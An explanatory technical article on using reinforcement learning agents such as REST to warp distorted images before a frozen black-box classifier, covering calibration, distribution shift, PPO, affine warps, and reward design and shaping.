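# Using reinforcement learning to transform out-of-distribution images for a frozen classifier

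## What does it mean to correct an image before a fixed classifier sees it?

An image classifier is a trained neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. In a number-plate reader, a camera photographs the plate and the classifier outputs a letter or digit for each character. This works very well on ordinary plates. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *REST*, consider plates crumpled in a collision. If the damage tilts a 7, the classifier may output a 1, probably with low certainty.

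Kim and colleagues propose straightening the 7 instead of retraining the classifier on crumpled plates. A separate program turns, stretches or shifts the picture, passes the result to the classifier, and repeats this until the classifier's output looks trustworthy. The classifier is called frozen because its weights never change. Only the program in front of it learns, and in reinforcement learning this program is called the agent.

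### From logits to confidence

"Looks trustworthy" needs a number. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, and the classifier gives the tilted 7 invented logits of 3.0 for "1", 2.0 for "7" and 0.5 for "9". The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6, which add up to 29.1. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probabilities in the table. The right-hand columns show what might happen once the digit is upright.

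| Class | Logit, tilted | Probability, tilted | Logit, upright | Probability, upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, whichever class it belongs to. Here it rises from 0.69 for the wrong class to 0.90 for the correct one. The true-label probability, which is the probability of the correct class, rises from 0.25 to 0.90. On a real road the correct label, 7, isn't available, so the system can compute confidence but not the true-label probability. It can optimise confidence as a proxy, or substitute, for getting the label right.

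Subtracting 10 from all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. A picture that resembles nothing in the training set can therefore still get a probability of 0.9 for one class if that class's logit is far enough above the others.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition as $P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. To measure calibration error, they group predictions into bins by confidence and compute the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the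 average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. They found that a small 5-layer network was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar pictures, so the standard description of neural networks as overconfident is now out of date for some of them. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, reached 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection with a calibration error of 0.094. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of 0.038.

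Calibration, though, describes averages over many pictures. An agent that edits one picture needs the classifier to rank versions of that picture correctly by confidence, with the upright 7 above the tilted one. An overconfident classifier can do this, and a calibrated one can fail to.

### Pictures unlike the training data

The tilted 7 is an out-of-distribution image, meaning it is unlike the images in the classifier's training set. The term often also covers objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a cat shown to a digit reader, but the work on correcting agents mostly concerns distorted images of familiar things. The general term for a mismatch between training data and the data a model receives in use is distribution shift.

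Distribution shift comes in several kinds, and editing the image suits one of them, covariate shift. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Its example is a driving system that learned in clear weather and then meets fog. A tilted 7 that is still a 7 also fits the definition. Rotating or brightening an image can't correct concept shift, in which the relation itself changes. For example, the same features of a road surface that meant "safe" when dry mean "unsafe" when wet.

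The edits also have to preserve the picture's meaning. In *DC4L*, Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) call a transformation semantic-preserving if a perfect classifier would give the same label before and after it. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees meets this definition, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees does not, because it becomes a 9. They also point out that a corruption generally has no exact inverse. A rotated picture can be turned back with little loss, but heavy noise destroys detail, so even the best sequence of edits may recover only part of the accuracy lost to it.

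This approach depends on the classifier being less confident on damaged images. Its confidence does fall, though by how much depends on the damage. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared two kinds of shift at the same loss of accuracy. Visible corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 points, while unseen subtypes of a known class, such as a dog breed absent from the training images, lowered it by only 9.9. Low confidence is therefore a better sign of damaged images than of new content, which supports using it here.

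The classifier's confidence is still an imperfect warning sign. Hekler and colleagues tested six architectures and found that distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. The usual fix is to rescale the logits by a factor fitted on labelled in-distribution images. This cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet, but it made the calibration of another recent model, EVA, worse on severely corrupted images.

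### Why leave the classifier alone?

Someone who has the classifier, its training data and enough computing time can retrain it on distorted pictures, but many users have none of these. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) study the strict version of the problem, in which a company runs the classifier on its own servers. The user sends in a picture and gets back a list of probabilities but can't see the architecture, weights or training data, so the classifier is a black box as well as frozen. Each query also takes time and costs money. Clarifai, the commercial service the researchers tested, charges $0.0032 per request.

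Other users have the weights but not the original training images. If they train the network further on new images alone, it can lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kim and colleagues add that the maker has already tuned the classifier to its ordinary inputs, so any change may make it worse at them. Putting an agent in front of the classifier does not remove that risk entirely, since the agent can spoil an image that needed no correction. But users can remove the agent and recover the original classifier, with its clean accuracy (its accuracy on undistorted images) unchanged.

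A black box creates a difficulty of its own. Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent: compute how a small change in each weight would change the error, then move all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. For a correcting network with weights $\phi$ that turns a picture $x$ into $x'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial x'}{\partial \phi}$$

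where $L$ is the error and $p$ the classifier's output. The factor in the middle describes how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Working it out means going backwards through the classifier's layers, and a black box returns only $p$.

This rules out ordinary gradient training, but one can estimate the missing factor by sending the classifier many slightly altered pictures and comparing its outputs. Zhang and colleagues report that a standard method of this kind uses 28 queries per picture. When they used it and two similar methods to make a classifier's predictions more decisive on low-contrast photographs, accuracy fell from 32.6% to 4.1%, 26.8% and 12.7%. Their own method uses gradients from a small second model that runs on the user's computer. Reinforcement learning does not need the missing factor.

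### Correction as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. The state is the information the agent has at a given moment, here the current version of the picture. An action is one change to the picture, such as a turn of 15 degrees to the left. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number such as the increase in the classifier's probability for "7". The agent then acts on the changed picture, and the process repeats until a stopping rule ends the episode.

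The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over the possible actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over an episode. A first action that earns no reward itself can therefore still be worth taking if it makes the next action more effective.

All of these choices can vary. For example, the agent of Lin and colleagues works on a batch of images at a time, and its state consists of three numbers that summarise the batch: average brightness, standard deviation and entropy.

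To see why no gradient has to pass through the classifier, look at the quantity that a large family of these algorithms, the policy gradient methods, computes at each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe it as an average over a batch of recorded steps. For $N$ steps it comes to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$$

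Here $\pi_w(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $w$ gives to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and the advantage $A_i$ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The classifier affects only $A_i$, through the reward, and the formula differentiates only the policy.

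Moczulski, Xu and colleagues (2015) had already used this approach in *A Controller-Recognizer Framework*. Their controller moved a cluttered canvas up, down, left or right until a handwritten digit lay in the central window, where a separate network read it. They moved the canvas with an ordinary imaging library, which cannot be differentiated through, so they trained the controller with REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method. They trained the digit reader either together with the controller (3.82% errors) or after it (4.79%), so the reader could adapt to the controller's behavior, whereas with a frozen classifier only the agent can adapt.

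Kim and colleagues train their agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy several times on that experience. Its objective excludes any further gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set limit, such as 20%, from its value when collection began. This keeps one lucky batch from ruining the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, training scored 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

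### Neighbouring methods

Several better-known techniques also aim at classifiers that cope with distorted pictures. The oldest is to put distorted copies into the training set, known as data augmentation. It needs access to the classifier's training, and Kim and colleagues object that covering every combination of rotation, shift and scale is extremely expensive, and that the resulting classifier often copes only with the distortions it trained on. (Someone has to choose the distortions for an agent's training too, so the second objection does not vanish when an agent takes over.)

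Spatial transformer networks are the most closely related method. In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) put a module inside the classifier. A small network takes the image and outputs the parameters of a warp, which are six numbers if the warp combines rotation, scaling, shear and shift. The module then calculates which point in the original image each new pixel comes from and blends the pixels nearest that point. Every step is differentiable, so the module and the classifier learn together from class labels alone, without labels for how far a digit was turned. On rotated handwritten digits, this cut a convolutional network's error rate from 1.2% to 0.7%. The module tends to learn to bring objects into one standard pose, which is called canonicalization, and a correcting agent does much the same. But training the module requires passing gradients back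 through the classifier, which is impossible if the classifier is a black box.

Test-time augmentation works with a black box. It makes several transformed copies of a picture, classifies them all and averages the predictions. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) averaged over the eight rotations and mirror images of tissue samples, which took eight times the computation. On their hardest dataset, accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points for general-purpose models and by half a point for models specialised in tissue. Zhang and colleagues used 64 queries per picture on corrupted ImageNet photographs and gained 0.1 points. Averaging can also turn many correct predictions into wrong ones, even where overall accuracy improves, as Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*.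 In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, a small study of 28-by-28-pixel medical images, Medeiros (2026) found that it lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. The average includes predictions from badly transformed copies as well as good ones. An agent relies on a single version, which is better than averaging if it has found the right one and worse if it hasn't.

Finally, test-time adaptation updates the classifier's weights while it is in use. No labels are available at that point, so the classifier has to learn from its own output. TENT, a well-known method, adjusts the weights to make predictions on the incoming images more confident. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 55.5% to 59.6%, but accuracy on foggy images fell from 65.7% to 2.2%. ETA, a more selective successor, averaged 65.8% with no such collapse, so the risk is manageable.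 It is still inherent in the approach because, as Maharana and colleagues explain, early mistakes feed into later updates and can compound.

A correcting agent usually learns before it is used. Lin and colleagues train theirs at design time on surrogate corruptions, which are artificial damage the designer chooses in the hope that the skill will transfer to corruptions the agent meets later. Kim and colleagues train on distorted pictures with known labels, using a reward based on the true-label probability. In use, the trained policy picks the warps and stops based on confidence. It has no labels and is no longer updated, so a bad correction to one picture does not affect how the system treats the next.

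## How does an agent learn to undo a warp?

REST has few enough parts to take apart completely. Kim and colleagues, all at Seoul National University, published it at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2020. The state is the current image and nothing else. The action is a list of seven numbers that describe a warp: one rotation, two scales, two shears and two shifts. (A shear slants an image, as italics slant letters.) A warp module with no learned weights applies the action $\theta$ to the image, and the result is the next state:

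$$S_{t+1} = T_\theta(S_t)$$

The agent has to learn which seven numbers to use for each image. It learns only from the classifier's response to each warped version and is never given the angle of a tilted digit.

### From seven numbers to a moved pixel

Kim and colleagues build the warp as a product of four matrices, for rotation, scaling, shear and shift:

$$T_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha & 0\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha & 0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}k_x&0&0\\0&k_y&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}1&h_x&0\\ h_y&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}1&0&d_x\\0&1&d_y\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

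Here $\alpha$ is the angle of rotation, $k_x$ and $k_y$ are the scales, $h_x$ and $h_y$ the shears, and $d_x$ and $d_y$ the shifts. A point $(x, y)$ is written as the column $(x, y, 1)$, with the extra 1 so that matrix multiplication can add a shift. The rightmost matrix acts first, so the shift comes before the shear, the scaling and the rotation.

Their example is a distorted 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The agent's first action on it was a rotation of 20.4 degrees, two scales of 1.1, no shear, and shifts of −4.9 and −4.4 pixels. Take a point 10 pixels to the right of the centre and 6 below it, measuring from the centre with $y$ pointing down:

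1. The shift moves it to (10 − 4.9, 6 − 4.4) = (5.1, 1.6).
2. The shear does nothing here. A horizontal shear of 0.2 would have added 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 to $x$.
3. The scaling multiplies both coordinates by 1.1, giving (5.61, 1.76).
4. The rotation gives $x = 5.61\cos 20.4° - 1.76\sin 20.4° \approx 4.6$ and $y = 5.61\sin 20.4° + 1.76\cos 20.4° \approx 3.6$.

The ink at (10, 6) therefore moves to about (4.6, 3.6). This fits the paper's description, in which the 9 turns clockwise, grows and moves towards the upper left. The order matters because the same numbers would move the point to (3.1, 5.6) if the rotation came first and the shift last.

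Any combination of these four operations is an affine warp, which takes only six numbers to describe, so REST's seven are partly redundant. The agent can turn a digit by rotating it or by combining two shears. For example, shears of −0.2 and 0.2 together turn the image by 11.3 degrees and enlarge it by 2%.

### Training

Kim and colleagues begin by making distorted images with known labels. They reason that a classifier for grey-scale digits was probably trained on MNIST, so they warp MNIST digits at random. They leave out the mildest warps so that no ordinary-looking digit gets into the set. Rotations, for instance, are between 20 and 50 degrees in either direction.

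A small network called the actor takes one of these images as input. It has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and it outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each of the seven parameters. A tanh function keeps each mean between −1 and 1, and REST maps that interval to the range allowed for the parameter. For example, an output of 0.5 means a rotation of 15 degrees or a scale of 1.05, depending on the parameter.

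The agent then draws its action from the distribution instead of using the mean. During training the standard deviation is 1, so the agent tries warps that differ from the network's current output. Schulman and colleagues had used the same kind of policy for simulated robots, but with a standard deviation that could vary.

Next, the module warps the image and the classifier returns its class probabilities. The reward is roughly the increase in the true-label probability minus a fixed penalty for each step. The episode continues from the warped image until the true-label probability passes a threshold or until the tenth step.

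PPO then turns the recorded episodes into an update. A second network of the same build, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from a given image. Suppose the critic expects a total of 2 from a tilted 9, and the warp the agent tried leads to a total of 3. The advantage of that warp is then about 1. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the policy term in the gradient has a simple form:

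$$\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s) = \big(a - \mu_w(s)\big)\,\nabla_w\, \mu_w(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent drew and $\mu_w(s)$ is the mean the network gave. If the mean was a rotation of 5 degrees and the agent drew 20, a positive advantage moves the mean for similar images towards 20, and a negative advantage moves it away. Over many images, the network learns to output the correct rotation without being given the correct angles.

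PPO's limit on each update applies to $r$, the new probability of an action divided by its old probability (strictly, a ratio of densities when actions are continuous). With a limit of 20%, one step contributes

$$\min\big(r A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any $r$ outside the interval by its nearest end. If $A = 1$ and $r$ has reached 1.5, the contribution stays at 1.2, so raising $r$ further gains nothing. If $A = -1$ and $r$ is 1.5, a bad action has become more likely. The minimum is then −1.5, the unclipped value, and the update still has a reason to reverse the mistake.

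Kim and colleagues used batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Training took about 7 minutes on rotated digits and 21 minutes on digits with all four kinds of warp.

### Why some images need several steps

In one step, the agent can change an image only by less than the distortions it has to undo. The last column of this table follows from the other two if each kind of warp is considered separately.

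| Warp | Distortion in the training images | Agent's range per step | Steps to undo the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 20° to 50°, either way | up to 30°, either way | 2 |
| Scale | 0.8 to 0.9, or 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 3 |
| Shear | 0.2 to 0.5, either way | up to 0.2, either way | 3 |
| Shift | 3 to 6 pixels, either way | up to 4 pixels, either way | 2 |

A digit shrunk to 0.8 of its size takes three scaling steps to restore because it has to grow by a factor of 1.25, and two enlargements of 1.1 give only 1.21. A digit tilted by 50 degrees is still 20 degrees off after the largest rotation. Even if the agent adds the rotation that the shears produce, it can turn the digit only about 41 degrees in one step.

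In practice, the agent often stops before the digit is upright. The tilts are spread evenly between 20 and 50 degrees, so two thirds of the digits start more than 30 degrees off. Yet the trained agent averaged only 1.34 steps on rotated digits. Every episode has at least one step, so at most 34% of them can have had two or more. This means at least about a third of all the digits started with a tilt above 30 degrees and finished after one warp. The most likely explanation is that the classifier can read a slightly tilted digit, and the loop ends as soon as the classifier can read it. With all four kinds of warp combined, the average rose to 3.00 steps.

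Kim and colleagues say they set the bounds to keep learning stable. Short steps also help because, after each one, the policy can judge the remaining error from a less distorted image. Lin and Lucey (2016), in *Inverse Compositional Spatial Transformer Networks*, tested this on warped MNIST digits, training the classifier together with the warping network. The error rate was 3.69% when the network predicted a single warp. It was 1.23% when the network was trained to correct its own result and applied four times, with the same number of weights.

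### Running the trained agent

In use, confidence takes the place of the true-label probability in the stopping rule. The rest of the loop stays as it was:

```
image = input picture
repeat at most 10 times:
    action = policy(image)             # seven numbers
    image = warp(image, action)
    probabilities = classifier(image)
    if largest probability > threshold:
        leave the loop
answer = class with the largest probability
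```

Kim and colleagues reduce the standard deviation at this stage, so that the agent mostly follows the network's output. They don't report the confidence threshold for stopping. A higher threshold requires more queries, but a lower one can end the loop when the image is only half corrected. Because the loop now depends on the classifier's confidence instead of the true label's probability, it can also end early on a confident wrong answer, which could not happen in training.

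The distorted 9 went through this loop four times. After the first warp, the classifier's confidence was still below the threshold, so the agent warped the image again. After the fourth, the 9 was upright, central and about as large as a typical MNIST digit. The reward has no term for being upright or central, but the agent arrived at that pose because the classifier had learned from digits in that pose.

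The example's shifts of −4.9 and −4.4 pixels are larger than the published limit of 4, possibly because REST adds the random noise after the tanh. The limits would then apply to the mean, and an individual action could exceed them.

If ten steps pass without success, the loop as Kim and colleagues describe it keeps the classifier's answer for the last image, even if the classifier was more confident about an earlier version. The program could instead store the version with the highest confidence without extra queries, since the classifier has already evaluated each one.

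The policy has no memory, either, so it can't tell whether it has just moved a digit left or the digit started there. Azimi, Raue and colleagues (2021) found in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Sequential Spatial Transformer Networks* that memory can help considerably. Their agent chose among ten small actions, such as a turn of 10 degrees or a shift of 4 pixels, for up to 40 steps, and they trained the classifier along with it. With only the current image as the state, the system correctly classified 91.0% of digits on a cluttered background. Adding the previous action and a recurrent network to track earlier ones raised this to 95.9%. On cluttered pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 70.3%. REST probably loses less by having no memory, because one of its actions can combine all four kinds of warp and most episodes on its easier tasks end in a step or two. The result still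 suggests that the image alone may not be enough in longer episodes.

### Even a good image gets warped

In the loop above, the warp comes before the first query, so REST warps every picture at least once, including those that the classifier would have read correctly. This is an inference from the published procedure, and Kim and colleagues report no accuracy for REST on undistorted images. The harm might be small, because an action that changes nothing (no turn, no shear, no shift and scales of 1) sits in the middle of all seven ranges, and the policy could learn to stay close to it. But the training set deliberately leaves out ordinary digits, and an episode ends as soon as the classifier reads the digit well, so the agent gets almost no practice at leaving a good image alone.

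Later work suggests that warping every image can reduce accuracy on undistorted ones. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) search for a good warp for each image instead of training an agent. When they warped every image, accuracy on undistorted images fell well below that of the classifier alone. The same happened with a spatial transformer, which also warps everything it receives.

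Their remedy is a pair of gates based on an out-of-distribution score, which is low when an image resembles the training data and high when it does not. The selection gate starts the search only if the original image's score is above a threshold. The acceptance gate keeps the warped version only if its score is lower than the original's. Together the gates restored most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy on distorted images fell somewhat because the selection gate lets some of them through uncorrected.

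REST could add a selection gate by querying the classifier once before the first warp and stopping if confidence is already high. Each distorted picture would then need one more query, or about 2.3 instead of 1.3 for rotated digits. The gate would leave an image uncorrected whenever the classifier is confident but wrong, such as when it classifies a distorted 7 as a 1 with high confidence.

Other designs build the decision to stop into the agent's actions. Azimi and colleagues include an action that does nothing, so an image that needs no more work can stay unchanged for the remaining steps. In *Automated Image Data Preprocessing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Sinn and colleagues (2018) give their agent one stop action for each class, alongside eleven flips and small rotations. Choosing the stop action for "7" ends the episode with the answer 7, and the agent can do this on the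 first move. When they tested the agent on MNIST digits that they had flipped or turned by 90 degrees, it classified most of them either immediately or after returning them to their original form. Because the same network chooses the transformations and names the class, this design doesn't carry over directly to a frozen classifier.

### Blur and lost edges

REST warps the result of the previous warp. Like the module in a spatial transformer, a warping program usually computes each new pixel by blending the old pixels around the point $(x, y)$ that it comes from. Jaderberg and colleagues write the most common rule, bilinear sampling, as

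$$V = \sum_{n,m} U_{nm}\,\max(0,\,1-|x-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|y-n|)$$

where $U_{nm}$ is the old pixel in row $n$ and column $m$. Only the nearest pixels, at most four of them, get a weight above zero.

Each round of blending blurs the picture a little. Shifting a row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Another half pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by one whole pixel would have given 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, with the bright pixel intact. Shifting can also lose pixels at the edges. If the agent shifts a digit 4 pixels to the left and then 4 back, anything that left the frame on the first move is gone.

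This second problem limits the agent's ability to undo a bad move. Tran and colleagues consider this ability essential for an agent that learns by trial and error, so every action needs an opposite. REST's ranges nearly provide this, since it can follow a turn of 20 degrees with one of −20, but the opposite action doesn't bring back content that has left the frame.

Spatial transformers had the same trouble, and Lin and Lucey solved it by passing on the warp's parameters instead of the warped image. In REST this would mean keeping a running product of the matrices and always warping the original:

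$$M_t = T_{\theta_t} M_{t-1}, \qquad S_{t+1} = M_t(S_1)$$

The policy would still receive a warped image at each step. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) describe this arrangement in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* as a way to preserve image quality and remove artefacts at the edges.

In Lin and Lucey's tests on warped digits, a standard spatial transformer had an error rate of 4.94%, and a version of the same size that took its pixels from the source image had 3.69%. Each made only one warp, so the gain came from recovering parts of digits outside the cropped input, and the tests didn't measure the effect of repeated blur. REST would probably gain less. It could recover what its own earlier warps had pushed out of the frame, but not the tail of a 9 that was already cut off in the image it received. The claims that repeated warping harms REST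 and that composing the warps would help are inferences from its design. The effect should be small where one warp is usually enough and larger where the agent needs three or more.

### What the agent needs

An agent first needs labelled images, though REST needs relatively few. When Kim and colleagues trained it on 1,000 warped digits instead of 55,000, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points for every kind of warp. They attribute this to exploration, which enlarges the training set by producing new versions of the digits in each episode.

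The designer also has to guess what data the classifier learned from. Kim and colleagues bar the agent from the classifier's training data to preserve the black-box setting, but the guess in their main experiment was exactly right, since the warped digits were copies of MNIST's own training images. Someone using an unfamiliar commercial classifier would have to guess less precisely. If the guess is poor, the agent practises on images that the classifier may misread even when they are upright, which makes the reward less reliable.

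A designer who creates the distortions also knows how to undo them, and could train a network to predict the correcting warp directly, without querying the classifier. Lin and Lucey did this in an experiment on crops of a single photograph. REST does not use this knowledge, but its reward tracks how well the classifier can recognize the image, and it could also learn from real damaged pictures that have a label but no recorded angle.

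Training the agent takes many queries to the classifier. Training episodes averaged 1.89 steps on rotated digits and 6.86 on digits with every kind of warp, and computing the reward takes one query per step plus one for the starting image. One pass through 55,000 digits therefore takes about 160,000 queries for the rotated digits and 430,000 for those with every kind of warp. At the $0.0032 per request that Zhang and colleagues report for Clarifai, this would cost about $510 and $1,380, though a classifier on the user's own computer has no such fee.

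Finally, the classifier has to return probabilities. If it returned only the winning class, the program would have no confidence score to compare with the threshold. During training, a warp that improved the digit without changing the predicted class would also look the same as one that did nothing.

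## How is the reward calculated, and why does its form matter?

Kim and colleagues tried two rewards for REST. Both start from $c_t$, the true-label probability of the current image, and $c_{t+1}$, the same probability after the warp. The simpler reward is the rise in its logarithm:

$$R_t = \log c_{t+1} - \log c_t$$

The one they settled on uses the remaining error, $1-c$, and subtracts 1 for every step:

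$$R_t = -\log(1-c_{t+1}) + \log(1-c_t) - 1$$

This section calls the two rewards the $\log c$ reward and the $\log(1-c)$ reward. Suppose two warps raise $c$ for a tilted 7 from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.95. Under the $\log c$ reward, the agent earns $\log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ for the first warp and $\log(0.95/0.6) = 0.46$ for the second. The $\log(1-c)$ reward depends on how much each warp shrinks the error, $1-c$, and subtracts 1 for each warp. The first warp halves the error from 0.8 to 0.4, so the agent earns $\log 2 - 1 = -0.31$. The second cuts it from 0.4 to 0.05, so the agent earns $\log 8 - 1 = 1.08$.

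| Change in $c$ | $\log c$ reward | $\log(1-c)$ reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.98 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.10 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 to 0.2 | −1.10 | −1.69 |

The $\log c$ reward for a given increase in $c$ is largest when $c$ is tiny. In the top row of the table, the classifier is still almost certainly wrong after the warp, yet the agent receives more reward than for any other move listed. The $\log(1-c)$ reward gives more weight to changes when $c$ is near 1, which is partly why Kim and colleagues chose it. They also wanted shorter episodes, so they added a penalty of 1 per step.

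With that penalty, a warp avoids a negative reward only if it divides the error by at least $e$, about 2.72. Starting from $c = 0.2$, the warp would have to raise $c$ to about 0.71. The warp to 0.6 therefore has a negative reward even though it helps. It can still be worth making, because the next warp has a reward of 1.08. The agent can't avoid the penalty by stopping early, because REST has no stop action. The penalty applies at each step until the true-label probability passes the threshold or ten steps are over.

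The $\log(1-c)$ reward also has no upper limit. A single warp from 0.2 to 0.99 earns 3.38, and one from 0.2 to 0.9999 earns 7.99, although the classifier predicts the same digit in both cases. The $\log c$ reward hardly distinguishes them, at 1.60 and 1.61. The unlimited reward gives the agent a reason to get the digit's pose exactly right instead of settling for a roughly readable digit. A program also has to cap this reward, because the logarithm is infinite if the classifier's output rounds to exactly 1.

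### Why a slow route can cost nothing

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the $\log c$ rewards add up to

$$(\log c_2 - \log c_1) + (\log c_3 - \log c_2) + \dots + (\log c_{T+1} - \log c_T) = \log c_{T+1} - \log c_1$$

Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is a telescoping sum that depends only on the first and last images. The agent can't change the first image, so it can increase the total only by improving the last one. For a given last image, the total is the same however many steps the agent takes to reach it.

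| Values of $c$ along the way | Steps | Total, $\log c$ reward | Total, $\log(1-c)$ reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.95 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.77 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.95 | 2 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.95 | 5 | 1.56 | −2.23 |

The logarithms in the $\log(1-c)$ reward also telescope, giving a total of $\log\frac{1-c_1}{1-c_{T+1}} - T$. The penalty for taking more steps therefore comes entirely from the 1 subtracted at each step.

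The cancellation is exact only without discounting. Nasrin (2026) makes this point in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, about an agent that edits summaries of the shape of data and earns a reward for each improvement. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Kim and colleagues don't state their discount factor. With a common value, 0.99, wasting one step before a warp that raises $c$ from 0.2 to 0.95 would lower the agent's discounted reward by about 0.016 under the $\log c$ reward. This gives the agent very little reason to hurry compared with a penalty of 1.

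### The link to reward shaping

The theory behind such rewards is two decades older than REST. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, but poorly chosen rewards can lead it to do something else. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Similarly, an image-correcting agent that earned a reward for every rise in $c$ and lost nothing for a fall could repeatedly tilt a digit and straighten it, collecting 1.10 each time $c$ went from 0.2 back to 0.6.

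Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for a move from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent then loses about as much by going back as it gained by going forward. There is a proof that adding such a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other kind of added reward may change it unless more is known about the task.

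The form of the reward makes a large difference in practice. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with PPO to cross small grids containing a wall or a line of lava. In one condition, the agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every episode. When the reward instead used distance to the goal as a potential, the trained agents succeeded in 97% of episodes on the wall task and 61% on the lava task.

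If $\Phi(s) = \log c$ and $\gamma = 1$, then $F$ is exactly REST's $\log c$ reward. But Ng and his co-authors add $F$ to a reward that already defines the task, and REST has no other reward. If shaping never changes which policy is best, what does the agent learn when there was no task to begin with?

The answer lies in how the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping changes the total reward of an $N$-step episode by

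$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on its actions and can therefore change the best policy. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit like REST's ten. (This condition is a later addition to the 1999 theorem, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.)

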